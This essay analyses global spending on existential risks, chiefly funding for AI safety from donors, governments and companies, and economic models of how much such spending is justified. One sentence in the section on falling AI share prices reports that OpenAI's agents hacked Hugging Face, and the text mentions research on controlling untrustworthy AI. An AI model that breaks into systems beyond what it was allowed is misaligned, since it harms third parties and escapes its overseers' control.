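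Unlike the nuclear budget, most of the other 96 percent has some bearing on the risk of extinction, though it is hard to say how much. A factory that can produce a new vaccine within weeks would be useful against an engineered virus as well as influenza. But an attacker could design a germ to evade vaccines, and research on a natural disease may then help very little.

Government spending is larger and harder to count. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, put American biosecurity spending at $24.3 billion in 2023, including military programmes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord cites an earlier figure of about $1.6 billion. Covid raised spending between the two estimates, but the 15-fold difference is mostly due to the Council's wider definition of biosecurity.

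A third American figure, $88.2 billion, is easy to mistake for annual spending. The Biden administration asked Congress for that sum in 2022 to spend over five years, an average of $17.6 billion a year, but Congress did not grant it. The 2024 count at first treated it as one year's budget and concluded that the United States accounted for about 90 percent of the roughly $100 billion that governments spend on biosecurity. A reader noticed the error, and the corrected figure of $24.3 billion reduced the American share of the same total to about a quarter.

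The correction also undermines the world total. The $100 billion estimate came from assuming that biosecurity accounts for about 1 percent of health spending, a share based partly on the mistaken American figure. If the total were right, other governments would be spending three times as much as the United States, which is hard to believe. The true total could well be half that or less.

More recent American budget figures cover fewer programmes but are more certain. In 2025 the three main federal accounts for medical defences against pandemics and biological attacks had about $2.8 billion: $1 billion for developing vaccines and drugs, $0.8 billion for buying them and $1 billion for the national stockpile. The $24.3 billion included other programmes too, so the difference is not a cut. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million,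 a change that the budget does not show. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to end a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies.

### Asteroids

Spending on asteroid defence is the easiest to count among these risks, because NASA gives it a separate line in its budget. The table combines figures from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) with later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

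| Financial year | Planetary defence ($ million) | NEO Surveyor's share ($ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | – | Actual |
| 2019 | 157 | – | Actual |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | Budget |
| 2026 | 304.2 | 266.3 | Request |
| 2027 | 346.3 | 305.5 | Projection |
| 2028 | 81.0 | 37.1 | Projection |

The projected fall to $81 million in 2028 comes from finishing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids that pass near the Earth. Spending on NASA's other planetary defense work stays at about $40 million a year.

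Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a committee's bill includes $283.7 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). NASA's spending has become harder to check. The Planetary Society points out that the 2027 request omits actual spending for the last completed year, which earlier requests always included.

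In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no funds, and the money came much later. Dreier notes that the case for searching was the same in 2005 as in 2019, and credits the growth in funding largely to other goals. NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Later, a mission to test whether a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid brought work to a laboratory in Maryland that had few other planetary missions.

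The European Space Agency announced €955 million over three years for its Space Safety programme, or about €320 million a year (*Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme*, 2025). That sum pays for forecasting solar storms and removing debris from orbit as well as work on asteroids, so adding all of it to NASA's total would overstate spending on asteroids.

Even planetary defence is not mainly about preventing extinction. An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a city or a region, but the one that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide. Astronomers have already found nearly all the nearby asteroids wider than 1 kilometre. The new telescope will mostly find smaller ones, so a strict count of spending to prevent extinction would leave out most of its cost.

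### Climate change

Climate change receives far more money than the other three risks together. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, put global climate finance at $1.9 trillion in 2023 and more than $2 trillion in 2024. This covers investment by governments, companies and households in things such as solar farms, power lines and electric cars. Most of these investors expect a financial return or are buying something for their own use.

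The total therefore overstates what the world gives up to limit warming. Suppose a power company builds a wind farm for $100 million when an equivalent gas plant would have cost $80 million. The full $100 million counts as climate finance, but the company has spent only $20 million more than it would have on the gas plant. If the wind farm had been the cheaper option, the company would have given up nothing by building it.

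Very little climate spending is meant to prevent extinction. Most of the existential risk from climate change comes from extreme warming, well beyond the 2 to 3°C that governments usually plan for, and few people build solar farms to prevent warming that severe. The money spent on adapting to a warmer climate, about $65 billion in 2023, goes to flood defences, irrigation and other measures that would be of limited use in a far hotter world. Spending dedicated to the existential risk would include research on how likely extreme warming is and how people could grow food if it happened.

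Lower emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming as well as moderate warming. Climate spending that isn't aimed at existential risk may therefore do more to protect humanity than dedicated spending on some other risks. Counting all or none of the $2 trillion spent on climate change as spending on existential risk would be misleading.

### Ice cream, McDonald's and dung beetles

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on making sure its own technologies do not destroy it. He put the ice cream market at $60 billion in 2018 and spending aimed at reducing existential risk at around $100 million, a ratio of 600 to 1. The comparison still holds, because even if such spending, including work on AI, had grown tenfold since then, the ratio would be at least 60 to 1.

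Ord also claimed more broadly that total spending on biosecurity, nuclear risk, AI risk and natural hazards was substantially less than ice cream sales. That claim is now doubtful. American biosecurity spending of $24.3 billion, $10 billion for nuclear risk and less than $1 billion for asteroids already add up to about $35 billion. If other governments together spend as much on biosecurity as the United States does, the total is about $60 billion. Whether ice cream sales still exceed spending on these risks depends on how broadly one defines biosecurity.

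Either version is good evidence that the world could afford to spend more on prevention, but whether it should depends on what the extra money would achieve. Prevention, unlike ice cream, is a public good, so low private spending on it doesn't mean that people care little about survival.

The McDonald's comparison is much narrower. Ord pointed out that the body responsible for upholding the ban on biological weapons, the small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than the average McDonald's restaurant. The office's budget has grown a little since member states added a post in 2022, but an average American McDonald's now sells about $4 million of food a year, so the comparison almost certainly holds. It does not cover total spending on countering biological weapons, which national governments fund mainly through their armed forces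 and health agencies.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and a budget of more than €70 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, because its members have never agreed on a way to verify compliance. Its budget is small partly because of that disagreement, which more money alone would not resolve.

In the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom compared research topics by number of academic papers, not by spending. He found far more papers in the database Scopus on dung beetles than on human extinction, and also more on snowboarding and *Star Trek*. The count showed that few scholars treated extinction as a subject of its own. But a search for "human extinction" would miss most papers on nuclear winter, pandemic influenza or asteroid orbits, since those subjects can be discussed without the phrase.

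The same search might still return more results for beetles, but it would be an even worse guide to research today. Georgetown University researchers counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, using a definition that included many problems far less serious than extinction. As with spending, the total depends on whether it includes work that is not mainly about extinction.

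## How much is spent on reducing risks from AI

Donors and governments will probably spend about $1.3 billion in 2026 on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe, compared with about $150 million in 2023. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on making their own models safe, which is mostly undisclosed. The 2026 figure is a sum of rough estimates, and anything from $0.8 billion to $2 billion is plausible.

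The estimate covers spending to prevent the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of advanced AI, through research, policy work and training for new researchers. It leaves out work on bias, privacy and job losses, as well as the millions that safety groups spent on the midterm elections.

### Growth since 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on reducing risks from AI was about $9 million in 2017. For 2020, Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million. Many of the field's early donors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

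In 2023, three funds alone gave about $80 million to reduce risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so the total without double counting was slightly lower.

### What philanthropists give now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants have also grown, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million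 so far in 2026.

A commitment can cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. Those two grants add $138 million to the total for 2026 but give the two groups about $58 million a year. If recipients spent every grant evenly over two years, they would spend about $675 million in 2026, which is half of the $1 billion committed that year plus half of the $351 million committed in 2025. If they spent every grant evenly over three years, they would spend about $510 million.

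At the end of 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, reported on its website that it had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk since 2018. In June 2026, it reported $266 million. The increase of $177 million in six months would imply about $350 million a year, but part of it may be past giving that Longview had not yet counted. A Longview employee has said that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. Those two years could account for nearly all of the $89 million, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023, so the older total was probably incomplete.

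The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, but that total covers all its causes, including life sciences and AI's economic effects. By July it had announced $130 million in grants. Even its "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so any estimate of the share that will go to AI safety is a guess.

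Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million this year, some of it for animal welfare and democracy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, plans to give $20 million to $40 million, mostly for AI.

| Funder | Low ($ million) | Middle ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 510 | 675 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 180 | 350 |
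| OpenAI Foundation | 50 | 130 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Smaller funders | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 710 | 1,120 | 1,790 |

The middle column assumes that Coefficient's grants last two years, counts Longview's six-month increase once, and treats the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million as if it were all for AI safety. The figures for smaller funders are kept low to avoid double counting, because several of them pass on money from donors already in the table. Tallinn and Moskovitz, for example, both pay into a new fund called Lightcone Commons.

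### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has the largest budget of any body of its kind. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and had about £66 million ($88 million) for 2025–26. By comparison, the American institute started with up to $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

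Together the three have about $105 million a year. The European Union's AI Office, the institutes in Asia and government research grants might bring the total to between $150 million and $200 million, but few governments publish a separate figure for this work.

Public spending in 2023 was about $70 million, slightly less than the three funds' $80 million. This estimate spreads the £100 million (about $125 million at the time) over two years, which comes to about $62 million a year. It also includes the US National Science Foundation's $10 million programme, minus the quarter or so that Open Philanthropy paid for. Some accounts of the field say that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that is true only if the whole £100 million counts as spending in that year. Since 2023, philanthropy has grown about 14-fold while public budgets have roughly doubled, so donors now spend about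 seven times as much as governments.

### What AI companies disclose

The leading AI companies do not appear to publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of their safety teams. One estimate for 2023 is about $32 million in total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the likely number of safety researchers, assumed to be between 5 and 40 at each company, by their salaries, then doubles the result to cover computing, offices and other costs.

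AI companies' safety teams have surely grown, and each researcher probably uses far more computing power. If five companies each had 150 safety researchers who cost $1 million a year apiece, together they would spend $750 million a year. But the headcount and the cost per researcher are invented, and nobody outside the companies can check them.

Even a company that wanted to publish a figure for its safety spending would struggle to decide what to count. For example, OpenAI helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The method makes harmful answers less likely, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) in-house because the work has for-profit value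 as well as a public benefit.

Companies announce their grants to outside researchers. In late 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million, and an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another $10 million. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its software (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These sums are small and give little idea of what the companies spend internally.

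### How a critic reaches $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who maps the groups that warn about AI, estimated the field's funding at $2.879 billion in October 2026, including both grants already made and projected grants. A year earlier, her total was more than $1 billion, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

One can easily reach a similar total from the funders' own figures and other public records. Weiss-Blatt's list may contain different items, but this one shows how such a sum adds up.

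| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, 2017 to about 2023 | 336 |
| The same funder's commitments, 2024 and 2025 | 519 |
| The same funder's commitments, 2026, partly projected | 1,000 |
| Money that Longview has directed since 2018 | 266 |
| A cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | 665 |
| Total | 2,786 |

Even an accurate total of this kind can be more than twice what the field spends in a year. It covers about a decade of giving, plus grants that recipients will spend in 2027 or 2028 and a gift that the Future of Life Institute can spread over many years.

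Another count by critics is much larger. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes a *New York Post* article about a Bull Moose Project report. According to that report, a network of donors around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The blogger calls the article deceptive. The $5.9 billion probably includes money for causes unrelated to AI, since only about 12 percent of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away by about 2023 went to AI safety.

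### Is the field well funded?

Weiss-Blatt mainly objects to where the money comes from. According to Roytburg, she traces much of it to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She concludes that the hundreds of groups warning about AI are a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further, arguing that this "propaganda money" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

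The funding is concentrated, with one organization providing 60 percent of philanthropic spending in the middle estimate above. But the evidence that this funding created public fear is weak. Donors' spending grew about 14-fold between 2023 and 2026, but Americans were no more concerned about AI ending the human race in YouGov's spring 2026 poll than three years earlier. Much of the new money arrived after that poll, and most of it pays for research rather than publicity, so it could still have an effect later. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Polls support his claim about what people fear.

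Critics have a better case that money is no longer what the field lacks most. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its own work, and says there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, it approved an initial $10 million for the institute, which is some evidence that the field has plenty of money. But Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, so some researchers could still use more funding.

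### Compared with investment in AI

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest more than $600 billion that year, mostly in data centers. The $1.3 billion that donors and governments spend on safety is about 0.2 percent of that. Adding the invented $750 million for the companies' own safety work would raise the share to about 0.3 percent.

Comparing safety spending with data center spending makes safety work look smaller than it is. Data centers also run email, shopping and video, and they cost a lot but employ few people, while safety money goes largely to salaries. Comparing the number of researchers on each side would give a less extreme ratio. The spending ratio also does not show how much safety research would be enough.

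AI safety spending alone is now about 13 times what Ord estimated for all work aimed at reducing existential risk. Ord compared his estimate with spending on ice cream, and using the AI safety figure instead lowers the ratio of ice cream spending to risk reduction spending to about 45 to 1.

### What AI wealth could add

In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the first 5 percent would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value then grew to $1.5 trillion and the board added 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent, worth $105 billion.

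Estimates of the pledge's value differ because they use different company valuations. Pillai put it at $48 billion in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, while Olson (2026) put it at $100 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* if the company reached $2 trillion in value. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* after the company's stock market listing in November, 5 percent would be worth $75 billion.

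None of this money is set aside for AI safety. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI threatens. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a separate charity, so Anthropic will keep control of how it gives. Even if the fund becomes one of the largest sources of giving in the world, it may not add anything to total spending on AI safety.

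Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The company also matched donations by early employees at three to one, and Olson reports that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. The OpenAI Foundation already owns a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, but it is uncertain how fast it will give the money away and to which causes.

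The largest figure is a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, who expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares.

How much would reach AI safety depends on what the new donors care about.

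| Share of the $40 billion that goes to AI safety | Amount per year | Compared with the 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.4 billion | A third as much again |
| 3 percent | $1.2 billion | Nearly double the total |
| 12 percent, as at Open Philanthropy up to about 2023 | $4.8 billion | Nearly five times the total |

People who have grown rich from AI also support other causes. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, describes a group who gave that sum to improve the lives of farmed animals. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to save lives in poor countries. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than donors and governments together spend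 on AI safety.

The money may also arrive slowly. SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* examines why many very rich people give far less than they say they hope to. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5 percent of a $75 billion stake each year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, it would give $3.75 billion a year across all its causes. Coefficient Giving is spending faster now partly so that organizations will be large enough to use the new money well if it comes.

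### If AI share prices fall

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient.

AI safety lost a large donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The exchange financed the FTX Future Fund, which had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. Recipients had to return many of the fund's later grants.

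Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals will lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have also invested heavily in AI. If so, such a fall would cost the older donors money at the same time as the new ones.

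An 80 percent fall would cut a $75 billion stake to $15 billion, which is still more than ten times what the field spends in a year. Organizations that had expanded because they expected ever-larger gifts would be in more trouble than the funders. Another commenter suggested that money would matter less after a crash, which is plausible if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, since researchers would then have more time. They would not gain that time if shares fell because the government shut down one company in favour of a rival, which Chen suggests could happen.

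Donors who hold Anthropic shares would have a conflict of interest even if share prices were steady. They lose money if a grantee's findings damage the company, and the grantee knows it. This can discourage the grantee from pursuing an awkward investigation even if the donor never interferes. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give, or by paying several years' grants in advance. Government institutes do not depend on such donors, but they account for only about an eighth of the $1.3 billion.

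## How much spending could be justified

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists have applied the same figure to human extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. How much a government should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

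### What a statistical life is worth

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together avert one expected death. Someone who would pay $10 to lower her chance of dying by one in a million would probably pay about $1,000 to lower it by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people like her each paid $1,000, they would spend $10 million and avert one expected death. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore about $10 million, which doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

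Researchers estimate the value of preventing one death either by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

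*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), starts from this figure. One percent of $10 million is $100,000, so if the danger comes at some point in the next twenty years, each person could pay $5,000 a year to avoid it. That is 5.9 percent of US output per person (about $85,000), though Jones gives it as 5 percent. This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If money could remove only half of the risk, the limit would be half as much.

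The 1 percent is a guess, which Jones considers conservative because AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds, the median answer was 1 in 15 million. At that probability, avoiding the risk would be worth only 67 cents per person. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists several biases that could distort the experts' answers too. But he also raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probability when the true one is unknown, which would usually mean spending more.

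The $10 million figure may not apply to such a large risk either. It is based on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is 100 times larger. Dana could pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk without changing how she lives, but paying $100,000 to avoid the larger one would mean giving up things she cares about much more, so she would probably pay less than that.

Extinction may not be exactly as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, questions whether societies would pay that much to prevent it, using asteroids as a test. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion over ten years and halved the risk from asteroids, averting some 4,000 expected American deaths. That comes to $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

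Chevalier's estimate is probably too low, because it counts an asteroid big enough to destroy one American city as if it would kill the whole population. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still small. This could mean that Americans care less about extinction than the standard figure implies, that Congress has neglected the problem, or that each country hopes another will pay for a defence that protects everyone.

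### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also points to the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people and governments limited economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If giving up 4 percent of one year's GDP was reasonable to avoid a 0.3 percent risk, then giving up 13 percent would be reasonable to avoid a 1 percent risk, or 1.3 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

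This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 0.3 percent died despite the lost output, so that figure does not measure how many deaths the lost output prevented. Many people who stayed at home were also protecting themselves from a visible danger, whereas spending on AI safety protects everyone from a danger that may not exist. Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated in 2020 that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

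### Jones's model

Jones's model adds what the simple calculation leaves out, the effect of spending on the risk. It describes a typical person living through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If humanity survives, the rest of the person's life is worth *V*, multiplied by a factor β because people give somewhat less weight to the future. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

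*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. Spending is at its best level when the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the extra chance of survival that dollar buys. In symbols, *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

Jones rewrites this condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

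Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an American who consumes $56,000 a year and whose life is valued at $10 million. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, which suggests that he had little evidence for either the effectiveness or the risk.

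For the full results, Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending. The parameter α determines how quickly it falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking what share of the removable risk spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. The table gives the baseline values and the ranges from which Jones randomly drew values for 10 million simulations.

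| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life today | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would lower the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones also assumes that a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, which partly answers the objection about large risks. The baseline doesn't count any benefit to future generations.

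In the published baseline, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. The figure is 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large and 23.2 percent if it is twice as large. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent. More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If a year's GDP could eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share would fall to 12.5 percent, because less money would be needed to remove most of that risk.

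Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. With a risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, as a minimum for optimal spending. Lashkari puts current American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, so even Jones's minimum would be a very large programme.

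*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also reaches a high figure. In its model, a planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the low probabilities that the AI researcher Yann LeCun gives. But the model assumes that the payment eliminates the risk entirely, so the figure is an estimate of what complete safety would be worth and doesn't show whether spending could achieve it.

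### When the best amount is zero

Nobody should spend anything if even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth. Jones gives a quick test for this, which multiplies three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline)
- the number of years in which to spend (10)
- what a person would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of income (0.6)

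Spending is worthwhile when the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the risk were a fifth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

However, Jones's formula should not include the second number, 10. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years removes roughly ten times as much risk as spending it for one year, but also costs ten times as much. The formula includes the extra benefit but leaves out the extra cost, because it measures spending as a share of ten years' income and the value of life in single years of income. Without the 10, the product is 0.3 (or 0.4 without Jones's approximations), so the best amount to spend on the baseline assumptions is zero.

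If Dana consumes $56,000 a year and pays 15.8 percent of it for ten years, the share recommended in the published baseline, she pays about $88,500 in total. This lowers her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the rest of her life ten years from now at $7.5 million, so a reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $25,000 to her, less than a third of what she paid.

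When the danger is ten years away, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year, with Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Chance of extinction with no spending (%) | Jones's formula (% of GDP) | With consistent units (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 33 | 8.3 |
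| 10 | 40 | 15.8 |

Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. By a rough recalculation using that threshold, some spending would be justified in only about one in six of Jones's main simulations, instead of two in three. The mismatch is in the March 2025 paper, and Jones presented the same results in slides that August.

Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent can still justify spending 8 percent of GDP a year. But Jones's claim that a 1 percent risk is enough no longer follows from the model, unless spending is more effective than Jones assumed.

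In the July slides, Jones listed the evidence on the effectiveness of spending as an open question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the danger from AI. Gan models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the main scenario, a developer that used all its computing power for safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the research reduced the danger at less than 57 percent of that rate, no policy would let the regulator keep both promises. The 2.9-month figure is based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on data.

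### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a simpler argument, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they count only the benefits to Americans. Their argument has five premises:

1. The risk is substantial. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together they make about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. Since at least five people in nine would die, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years.
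2. Governments know of measures that would help, such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. A decade of these measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion.
3. They would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. A statistical life is worth at least $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range.
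5. Governments should fund safety measures whose benefits exceed their costs, as American agencies already try to do.

Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, more than the $400 billion cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to people who are already alive.

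The first premise depends less on Ord's guesses than it seems to. Leaving out nuclear war, which might not kill 5 billion people, lowers the risk per decade only to about 1.35 percent. For readers who distrust every estimate of an unprecedented disaster, Shulman and Thornley also make an argument based on Covid. It cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on Shulman and Thornley's list cost about $30 billion a year, so they could pay for themselves even if they prevented nothing worse than another Covid.

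The third premise is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and their best estimate is five times as high, but they offer no measurement to support either figure. On their cautious figures, the measures have to remove at least 0.062 percentage points of risk to be worth the money, which is about a thirtieth of the total risk they estimate. If the risk were a tenth of their estimate, the measures would have to remove about a third of it.

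Their assumption is also far more optimistic than Jones's. They expect $400 billion to reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, while in Jones's baseline a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces it by 0.25 points. They therefore assume that each dollar reduces risk about 30 times as much. The two works estimate different risks, but neither contains evidence that could settle a difference that large.

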